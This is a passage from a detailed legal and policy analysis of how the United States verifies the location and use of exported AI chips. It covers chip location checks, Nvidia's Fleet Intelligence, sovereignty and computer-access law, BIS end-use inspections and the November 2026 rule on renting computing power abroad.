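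Industry groups have criticized the bill mainly on feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and a letter from CCIA and other industry associations asked Congress to evaluate the technology with the government's standards institute before requiring anything. Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia already offers a product that does part of what the bill would require, which is better evidence of feasibility.

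### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025, is optional software that data-centre operators install on their own machines to manage large numbers of chips. It reads measurements such as power use, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and errors, and lists the chips present and the software they run. According to an earlier report by TRT World, the location feature confirms a chip's identity through security functions built into recent Nvidia processors, and estimates its position from the delay in communicating with servers run by Nvidia.

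The results go mainly to the operator. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes the technology site TechCrunch as saying that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. The claim about data is hard to reconcile fully with a service that uses Nvidia's servers and, according to Nvidia's announcement, a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. However, Nvidia can host data without having the right to read it, and how much it is allowed to see depends on the terms of the service.

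On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make its location software compulsory for some cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these firms will use it to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. So a Malaysian operator may have to run the software under its contract with Nvidia and show the results to a US agency, although Congress has not yet made any such check compulsory.

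The software covers more than 100,000 processors, while Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips. A smuggler will not install it, but it can still expose a diversion indirectly, because an operator that bought 10,000 chips and can show only 7,000 has to explain where the other 3,000 are.

### Is the signal an official act?

Signals constantly cross borders without anyone's permission. When a BIS official in Washington opens a Malaysian ministry's website, a computer in Malaysia processes a request from a US agency, and nobody calls that a breach of sovereignty. Almost everyone would call it a breach if the same official broke into the ministry's computers to copy its files. The physical effects of a location check are much closer to those of the website visit, but its purpose is closer to that of a search.

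The most detailed treatment of such questions is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 of 2017. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and it binds no state. Under its Rule 4, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The group agreed that this could include operations that damage equipment or stop it working, but not on whether milder intrusions count. A timing signal damages nothing and occupies the chip for an instant, so the agreed part of the rule would give a host state little basis for objecting to it.

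The manual also recognises a violation where one state interferes with or takes over another's governmental functions, such as law enforcement, even if it causes no damage. Rule 11 accordingly applies the Lotus limit to enforcement by cyber means, which needs the host government's consent or a specific grant of authority in international law. A host state could argue from these rules that BIS is doing police work, because it sends the signal to find violations of US law. BIS could answer that it is only sending a query from its own territory to a machine set up to reply. The group accepted that a state acts within its own territory when it reads publicly available material online, even if the server is abroad. An operator that deliberately opens its chips to the landmark server has similarly made information available, though only to that server and not to the public.

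Governments are divided too. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that sovereignty does not create a general prohibition on cyber operations beyond the existing ban on coercive intervention. In 2019 the French defence ministry said that a state's unauthorised penetration of French systems could breach French sovereignty. A signed reply that the operator has permitted is probably lawful on either view. If BIS tricked or forced a chip into replying, France would have grounds for complaint, but Britain might not unless it treated the act as foreign law enforcement.

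Police have tested these limits with remote searches. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job offer, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence, and Russia's security service opened a criminal case against an FBI agent. In 2015 the FBI took over a child-abuse website called Playpen and sent its visitors' computers code that made them send back their real network addresses. Much like a location check, the code was meant to find out where the machines were. It reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries.

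Ahmed Ghappour, a law professor, argued in 2017 that such operations violate the sovereignty of the countries where the computers sit and invite retaliation. Orin Kerr and Sean Murphy replied that governments had mostly cooperated with the investigations, and that the law was too unsettled to call them violations. Playpen is an imperfect precedent for location checks. Governments had good reason to welcome leads on child abuse, but Malaysia may not welcome the enforcement of US trade policy. On the other hand, a chip's operator can consent to a location check, whereas the FBI's targets had not consented to its searches.

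The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime gives such consent a limited legal effect. Under Article 32(b), police in one member state may access data stored in another without asking its government, if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person with authority to disclose the data. But the article binds only the convention's members, and it was a main reason for Russia's refusal to join. The United Nations cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in 2025, has no equivalent. Even between members, it is doubtful that an operator's consent is voluntary if refusing means receiving no more chips. A new timing measurement also may not count as "stored" data.

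The host state has its strongest argument if BIS itself sends the challenge, because a US government agency would then be gathering evidence to enforce US law. BIS would also need the consent of whichever state hosted its landmark server. Both Singapore and Malaysia could reasonably object to an American agency running equipment in Singapore to police chips in Malaysia.

If Nvidia sends the challenge under a sales contract, the ban on foreign law enforcement does not apply directly, just as with a private inspection. A legal requirement to carry out the checks need not change this. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if it exercises governmental authority given to it by law. A general duty to fit a mechanism and report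 failures looks like ordinary regulation, similar to the duty on banks to report suspicious payments, but an order from BIS to locate a particular chip looks like an instruction. If so, the United States would be responsible for the result. Buyers may care less about this distinction. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled.

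If the operator checks its own chips and reports the result to BIS, the host state has no foreign act to object to and can at most dispute the operator's freedom to send the report. However, an operator that has sold its chips to China will not report this honestly. Signed timing reduces the problem, because the operator cannot make a distant chip's reply arrive faster than the speed of light permits, or forge the chip's signature without the key. An independent landmark could also sign the measured time, and the operator would then pass on the measurement, or only a yes-or-no answer. This arrangement has the strongest legal position of those considered here and provides nearly as much evidence as a direct check by BIS.

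### Laws on access to computers

Sending a signal to a chip may break the host country's law even if it does not breach that country's sovereignty. Singapore's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function for the purpose of gaining unauthorised access to a program or data. The act can apply to a person outside Singapore if the computer is in Singapore. Malaysia enacted a similar offence in 1997, and both laws follow a British model from 1990. A chip performs a function when it signs a number, and if its reply gives the sender data held on the machine, the case depends on whether the sender was authorised to access that data.

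The operator can normally authorise access to its own machines, and Nvidia's contract can require it to do so. In a bare-metal rental, however, the tenant controls the software, so an operator that gives Nvidia access may be granting permission that only the tenant can give. To avoid this, the operator can write a right to location checks into the rental contract, or run the checks through management hardware that the tenant does not control.

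European Union law is narrower on hacking. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally access an information system without right by infringing a security measure. Sending a request to a service that the operator has left open for such requests does not infringe a security measure.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known as the source of cookie banners, is the EU rule more likely to apply to a location check. It requires the consent of the "subscriber or user" before anyone stores information in that person's terminal equipment or gains access to information already stored there. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment on cookies that the information need not be personal. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, interprets "access" to include instructing a device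 to send information back.

Read literally, these terms may well cover a data-centre chip:

- EU law defines terminal equipment as equipment connected, directly or indirectly, to the interface of a public telecommunications network. A server with an internet connection fits this, while an isolated cluster does not.
- A subscriber can be a company, so the operator or a corporate tenant may qualify.
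- The chip's identity and the inventory that Fleet Intelligence reads are stored information. The reply time alone is not, since it comes into being during the check.

The directive's purpose, however, suggests that the rule does not cover AI chips in data centres. Its preamble describes terminal equipment as part of the user's private sphere, which fits a telephone much better than a rack of processors. A court could rule either way, so a cautious vendor would assume that the rule applies.

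Consent from the right party solves most of the problem, and for a rented server that party may again be the tenant. The article also exempts access that is strictly necessary for an online service the subscriber or user has explicitly requested. An operator that installs Fleet Intelligence to watch for overheating chips has requested such a service. The exemption fits a location check for BIS much less well, because the operator did not ask for export enforcement. The same software could therefore need consent to report location but not to measure temperature. If the location can be linked to a living person, data-protection law also applies.

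### China, the H20 and the Clipper chip

China acted against chip tracking without having to decide any of these questions. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It relied on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, which it could apply to Nvidia because the company sold in China.

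Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control, and the regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The regulator's concern about future chips was better founded, because the Senate bill of May 2025 directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to verify workloads. The June 2026 amendment mentions neither, though it still lets Commerce study any other method for preventing unauthorised use.

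Five days after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He addressed it as much to Washington as to Beijing, and compared proposals for built-in controls to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each Clipper chip had a secret key, and two government agencies each held one part of a copy, so that police with legal authority could combine the parts and listen. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could get around this access. The chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to confirm that a call carried the data police needed. A user could try random values until a false one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, and then make a call that police could not decrypt. Few people bought the device, and the government abandoned it within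 a few years.

The comparison to Clipper is weak on technical grounds. Clipper gave the government a way to read private conversations, whereas a location check uses a key that signs messages and does not decrypt anything. No agency needs a copy of that key. Someone who stole it could lie about where a chip was but could not use it to read a tenant's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues instead that the bill's text rules out kill switches, which is less convincing because of how the clause is worded.

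Reber's comparison is stronger on security and trust. Added firmware gives attackers more code to exploit, and foreign customers had little reason to buy an American telephone that American police could tap. A buyer in Malaysia or China cannot easily confirm that a chip's firmware only answers timing requests, and has to consider what Congress may require next. Foster has said he will introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip can connect. Under such a law, chips that a Malaysian operator had paid for could stop working if its licence lapsed. The people who wrote the June 2026 amendment said they were not asking for that.

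## Inspectors inside another country's data centres

A chip that is switched off or still in its box sends no location signal, so somebody has to enter the building and read the labels to count such chips. BIS calls its visits end-use checks. It makes a pre-licence check before the goods leave, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification afterwards, to see whether the buyer still has the goods and uses them as promised. In guidance on military parts, BIS told exporters that it may check any item subject to the EAR, even one that needed no licence.

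### How a check works

A BIS analyst starts a check by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for a risky shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the next steps. Once a supervisor approves the choice, the analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, who works for BIS at a US embassy or consulate, then agrees a date with the host government and visits the site. Sometimes a team of special agents flies in from the United States instead. These teams also meet host government officials, according to BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015).

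The supervisor then rates the check "favorable" if the buyer is complying, or "unfavorable" if there are signs of misuse or diversion. The rating is "unverified" if the officer could not finish the check, for instance because the company refused entry or nobody could find it.

After an unfavourable or unverified result, the analyst is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list so that BIS examines its later licence applications more closely. BIS can also place an unverified company on its public Unverified List. Suppliers then cannot use licence exceptions for that company and need a signed statement from it before they ship, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. A company can therefore lose supplies after a refusal, even if nobody has found that it did anything wrong.

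BIS often failed to follow up. Of 94 checks with an unverified result in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, only eight led to a listing on the Unverified List. In one case, a company ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, although its papers gave a location there. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody submitted its name.

BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. BIS does not give the number of officers in the report, but in recent years it has had about a dozen, including one in Singapore who covered most of Southeast Asia. The Japanese firm Timewell reports that the 2026 budget pays for doubling the number abroad, but the new officers may not have arrived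 yet.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS approved 62 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about one check for every 10,000 exports, though the export total appears to include goods of every kind, most of which BIS has no reason to inspect. A more serious finding is that, of 642 checks BIS approved over five years, 23 never took place, and BIS's managers learned this only from the audit. BIS disputed the auditors' wording but accepted their recommendations.

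### What an inspector can find

Before an inspector compares serial numbers in a data centre, Avellar and Grunewald would have the operator send its export licence, an inventory and a map of the racks. The inspector can then make do with a small random sample. If a share *p* of a large inventory is missing and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

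1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 29 at random has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss. If only one in a hundred is missing, the inspector must check 299 to have the same chance.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot fake a chip. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them a co-founder, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. A stronger test is to make a running chip sign a message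 with its secret key, as in a location check.

Setting up dummies takes time, so inspections work better with little warning. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticises the Chip Security Act on this point because it would accept "periodic" site audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. But a foreign official who needs the host country's permission has to request it, and the operator may learn of the request weeks before the inspector arrives. The host could solve this by agreeing in advance to short-notice visits, but that is much more to ask than permission for a single visit.

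### Consent and pressure in China

An export control officer abroad cannot force a company to accept a visit and must leave if it refuses. The United States can argue that such a visit is not an exercise of American power, since diplomats may gather information by lawful means. But diplomats must also respect local law, and in October 2007 China's Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese organisations to host foreign governments for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission. *Export Controls* (2008), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the ban and the dispute over it.

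China had long restricted the number and scope of American visits. By 2002 some 700 checks were outstanding. In October 2003 Kenneth Juster, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, said the United States needed to make routine checks in China if it was to base licensing decisions on buyers' good faith, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China*. He was implicitly threatening to grant Chinese buyers fewer licences.

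In April 2004 the United States and China exchanged letters on an End-Use Visit Understanding, which set out procedures for visits and let the United States make more of them. The text is classified, but GAO reports that BIS can use the procedure only for shipments covered by an End-User Statement from the Chinese ministry. China thus kept control over which shipments the United States could follow up. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) extended the End-User Statement requirement to most licensed exports worth more than $50,000.

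Six months after the exchange of letters, Juster said the visits were on schedule and had found no diversions. Two years later, however, the two governments still called "full implementation" essential in a joint statement published by BIS (2006).

By 2022 checks in China had stalled again. On 7 October that year Matthew Axelrod, BIS's head of enforcement, introduced two deadlines. If a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS moves to put the company on the Unverified List. If the obstruction lasts another 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reports that BIS added 31 companies that day, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, all 31 were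 in China, and the second deadline started at once for companies already on the Unverified List.

The number of approved checks then almost quadrupled. In December 2022 BIS removed 25 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because the Russian government had not allowed checks. This suggests that the threat worked on China and failed on Russia, which had already lost most of its American supplies. But China also lifted its Covid restrictions that December, which would have made visits easier anyway. The increase in visits also doesn't show that fewer goods were diverted. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

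China's agreement legally counts as consent even if China agreed under pressure. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Some states at the 1969 conference that adopted the convention wanted economic pressure to make a treaty void too, but the conference only condemned it in a separate declaration.

The 2022 policy is harder to defend as fair to companies. Lawyers at Paul Hastings point out that BIS can now put a company on the Entity List purely because of what its government did. A Chinese company that wants the inspection may be legally unable to host it. BIS can reply that an unchecked shipment is equally risky whoever blocked the check. That justifies refusing further shipments, but it doesn't show that the company deserves blame.

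### Supercomputers under guard

The closest precedent for AI chips is the supercomputer. In the 1980s the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to attach safeguards to supercomputer exports. India wanted a Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The US government feared that the machine would help weapons research, and instead approved a smaller model, the Cray X-MP/14, for weather forecasting in New Delhi. The conditions went far beyond occasional visits and included monitoring by the company's staff. India accepted them, and in 1988 set up a state centre to build its own supercomputers.

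The EAR later listed possible conditions of this kind. A buyer might have to guard the machine day and night, keep logs of who used it and for what, and admit inspectors from the US government or the exporter. Security staff at the site could go well beyond checking the machine's location, by inspecting programs before they ran and stopping any job that broke the terms of the licence. The exporter had to post its own people there or keep them available to advise.

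GAO reviewed these controls in 1998 and found that the US government made only limited efforts to check whether buyers kept to the conditions, leaving most of the monitoring to exporters. It also found that a traditional post-shipment visit could confirm that a computer was there, but not what it was being used for. Officials from the US weapons laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide the computer's real use. By then Congress had required a visit for every computer above a set speed that went to certain countries, including China. China agreed to a procedure for these visits in June 1998, but kept the right to refuse any request.

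A supercomputer of the 1980s was one machine in one room, usually owned by a public body. When the Indian government accepted Cray's monitors, it consented as both buyer and host country. An AI data centre holds thousands of servers, and the host government is usually neither the buyer nor a party to the contract. Such a data centre would also need far more monitors, and BIS already struggles to complete the short visits it has approved.

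### Official visits, licence conditions and private audits

An official visit with the host country's consent has the firmest legal basis. It may also be the most effective if local officers take part, as they did when BIS visited Megaspeed in Singapore, because they have powers that BIS lacks. But the host can delay or refuse, and the United States depends on the host's goodwill for each visit unless there is a standing agreement.

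BIS can also require the buyer to agree to checks in advance, as a condition of the export. Under one licence exception, for example, private buyers of certain military parts must agree in writing to end-use checks. The Validated End User programme of 2007 applied the same idea to whole companies. BIS vetted selected Chinese firms, which could then receive certain goods without individual licences. In return, they agreed to keep records and allow on-site reviews.

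That agreement alone was not enough when BIS first attempted such a review. BIS had approved the first five companies without settling the terms of these reviews with the Chinese government. China's ministry insisted on using the 2004 understanding or negotiating a new one, and asked BIS to approve no more companies in the meantime. BIS requested one review under the 2004 procedure, but the two governments postponed it while they negotiated. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the matter was settled. BIS disagreed and continued it there until it revoked the Chinese authorisations in September 2025.

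In 2024 BIS created a version of the programme for data centres. Approved operators could receive AI chips without a licence for each shipment if they accepted site reviews and inventory reporting. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that the November 2026 rule formally rescinds the data-centre programme. If so, the programme's special duties no longer apply as a general scheme, and BIS has lost its only general rule requiring foreign data centres to keep inventory logs. BIS can still request ordinary end-use checks and write inspection terms into individual licences. Licence terms now matter more because many more sales to Malaysia and its neighbours need a licence.

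A private audit relies on the sales contract. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would check customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips were still where they were authorised to be, according to CBS News. Katten advises data centres to include rights to audit customers and to suspend or end service in their contracts. A company with local staff can arrange an audit faster than an embassy can, usually without asking the host government. However, the sales contract gives Nvidia no right to enter the sites of a customer's customer, who is the most likely smuggler. Nvidia also loses a buyer whenever it reports one, so an auditor with no stake in the sale would be more credible.

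These routes work better together. A licence condition can require the buyer to admit inspectors, an agreement with the host country can make an official visit lawful, and private auditors can do the routine chip counts. None of them settles who may enter a building that several companies share.

### The door, the cage and the serial number

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data hall in Johor. A Singaporean firm keeps 100 servers containing 800 AI chips there in a locked cage, and rents the servers as bare metal to an Indonesian software company. BIS licensed the sale to the Singaporean firm and now wants its officer in Singapore to cross the border and count the chips.

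| What the officer wants to do | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Carry out a check in Malaysia | The Malaysian government |
| Pass the door and walk through the hall | The Malaysian landlord |
| Enter the cage and read the labels on the servers | The Singaporean owner of the chips |
| Read the chips' own serial numbers by software | The Indonesian tenant, or the owner if it kept separate management access |
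| Switch off a server and open it | The owner, and the tenant unless its contract allows interruptions |

Singapore's consent does not help, although the officer and the owner of the chips are both based there. Malaysia's consent removes the sovereignty objection, but it does not oblige the landlord to let the officer in.

The landlord is the easiest party to overlook, because it bought no chips and may have signed nothing with Nvidia or BIS. Colocation contracts commonly let customers bring visitors, so the Singaporean firm can probably bring the officer as a guest. The landlord may still insist on an escort and forbid photographs, because other customers' machines are in the same hall. A ban on photographs would rule out the dated ones that Avellar and Grunewald want as evidence. The landlord may also hold a spare key to the cage for fires and repairs, but using it to let in an inspector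 would probably breach its contract.

Inside the cage, the officer can read the label on each server, but after the Super Micro case a label alone is poor evidence of which chips are inside. The chips have their own serial numbers, which the owner may be able to read with software if it kept a separate management connection. Otherwise, either the tenant has to help or somebody has to open the machine, which interrupts the tenant's work.

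BIS could deal with most of this before the chips leave by licensing the sale only if the owner puts a clause admitting inspectors in every rental contract and uses a hall whose landlord also admits them. For chips already installed, each party would have to agree separately. Malaysian officers with a warrant could override the landlord, the owner and the tenant, but they would normally need to suspect a breach of Malaysian law, not just of the EAR.

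Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that doesn't require inspectors to enter the data centre. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. They think the burden would be small, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 chips a year. The owner would still need the right to interrupt its tenant's work, and Malaysia could object to an embassy serving as an inspection post. A chip smuggled into China could also be returned before the deadline, since a courier can fly from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company, whose records should show where the parcel started.

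## Rules on who may rent computing power abroad

Counting the chips in a Malaysian data centre can show that none are missing, but not who is using them. The Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur did not need to smuggle chips, because their employer had rented servers there. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips without a US licence, but A&O Shearman explains that they could rent time on them in other countries. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as users of such data centres.

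The US government added section 744.24 to the EAR on 19 November 2026 to stop this. The section is part of an interim final rule that took effect immediately, but the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### What needs a licence

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain customers a "significant volume" of computing power. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

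The test depends on where a company or its parent is based, not on where its staff work. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Shanghai company meets it, while a French company with an office in Shanghai does not. Group D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). According to the same article, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

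A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold. Four GB300 NVL72 racks, the model that appears in the Shanghai loan papers, are also enough. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this threshold.

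TPP measures speed, not the amount of computing done. The rule, read literally, covers a tenant that rents 800 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 700 for a year, although the second could train a far larger model.

To stop operators from splitting a customer's chips between buildings, BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a single whole. Three unconnected operators could apparently each rent 600 H100s to the same Chinese company without any of them crossing the threshold. If the company joined the three sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they had become linked.

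Suppose a Malaysian operator has 2,000 H100s, which it bought lawfully before the rule. It can rent them out in several ways:

| Rental | Aggregate TPP for covered companies | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 chips to one Chinese-owned tenant | 9.5 million | No |
| 800 chips to the same tenant | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 chips each to two Chinese-owned tenants | 12.7 million | Probably, because BIS appears to add such tenants together |
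| 800 chips to a Singaporean developer training a model for a Beijing company | 12.7 million | Yes, if the operator knows |
| 800 chips to a Chinese-owned online shop, used only to suggest products | 12.7 million | No, if BIS receives a report |
| 800 chips to an Indian company working for itself | None | No |

An online shop can benefit from an exception for commercial recommender systems. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese-owned video app could therefore rent thousands of chips to choose which videos its users see, but it would lose the exception if it used some of them to generate videos. BIS justifies this by saying that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national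 security. However, the chips are identical, and an operator often can't see which job a tenant is running.

### When a change of tenant becomes a transfer

Suppose the Malaysian operator starts with the first rental in the table, and in January 2027 the tenant asks for 200 more chips. The chips stay in their racks and the operator still owns them, but according to WilmerHale, BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence before it agrees. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Section 744.24 also has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

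Besides warning the operator about such changes, the seller must find out who the operator's customers are. National Law Review describes this as diligence two layers deep, because the seller has to collect the operator's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This puts pressure on the operator to tell a foreign company who owns its customers, even if its contracts or local privacy law forbid it.

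A rental of 600 chips can also trigger a licence requirement if the data centre is small. Since 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a company with Chinese headquarters. BIS now reads this to include a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. In the example the tenant uses 600 of 2,000 chips, or 30 per cent. If the operator had only 1,000 chips, the tenant would use 60 per cent, and the older rule could apply even though the rental is far below the new threshold.

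BIS says this was already the law before November, and that companies which broke it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable", while the Straits Times reported that such rentals were legal until the new rule. BIS has a reasonable case where someone built a data centre for a single Chinese customer, since that is hard to distinguish from buying chips on the customer's behalf. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rentals, and BIS's published advice suggested that it did not cover them. American courts have refused to uphold penalties where an agency gave no fair warning of how it read its own rule, so BIS would struggle to punish an exporter for relying on that advice.

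### Ninety days for existing rentals

Operators that provided a significant volume of computing power to covered companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open which arrangements qualify for this period.

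The legal basis of the deadline is also unclear. An operator that continues to rent 800 chips to the same Chinese company it has served since 2025 is not exporting anything. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. The stated consequence of not having a licence is that the operator will "face future export restrictions". BIS would therefore be using its control over future supplies to end a service that it may have no direct power to forbid.

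### Five destinations and American operators

The rule's second part concerns where chips go, regardless of who will use them. It introduced the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight reports a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain pre-approved entities.

In the five countries, a recipient with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent needs no licence under this part, but the supplier must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could supply part of a chip registry, but only for the companies that BIS considers safest. A Malaysian company needs a licence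 for the same chip. In reviewing each application, BIS considers US security and foreign policy, the quality of Malaysia's export controls, and Malaysia's cooperation with BIS.

For new chips in these countries, BIS can control rentals more simply through the destination requirement. It can grant a licence on condition that the operator rents nothing to Chinese companies, much as its January 2026 licence terms for China restrict remote use. Section 744.24 is needed for rentals in countries where a chip sale needs no licence, and in data centres that already have their chips.

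The two parts are hard to reconcile. A change of end user is enough to count as an in-country transfer, so if a tenant is an end user, every new tenant in Kuala Lumpur could require a licence, even one renting a single chip. BIS is very unlikely to intend this, since it would make the 12,000,000 threshold pointless in the five countries it considers riskiest. But BIS then has to explain why a tenant matters to a "transfer" only when the tenant is Chinese-owned and the rental is large.

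### Does the statute cover renting?

BIS draws its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises control over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items" (commodities, software and technology), whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. A separate power over people's activities covers only US persons, and only listed subjects such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. A Malaysian company that sells computing time is not a US person, so BIS must show that the company exports, reexports or transfers an item when it rents computing time to a customer.

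For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that its export rules did not restrict who could rent computing power abroad. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The user sends in data and receives results, while the computer stays where it is.

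BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access to what BIS can control under the 2018 act. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS had thought it needed the bill, and finds it notable that the government has now claimed the power without it.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who said they had never seen such a thing. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. The authorship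 alone probably does not invalidate the rule, because the Commerce Department issued it.

The government can answer most of these points. Its best argument is that section 744.24 regulates chips, not the service itself. Export law has long forbidden people to supply ordinary goods for certain uses. For instance, a company may not knowingly ship a pump to a chemical-weapons plant, even if it could ship the same pump to a brewery without a licence. Running computing jobs for a Chinese company is also a use of a chip. The 2009 opinion was about a different question, whether a cloud provider exports anything to its user. BIS can still answer no and forbid the sale of chips to a provider whose customers it considers dangerous.

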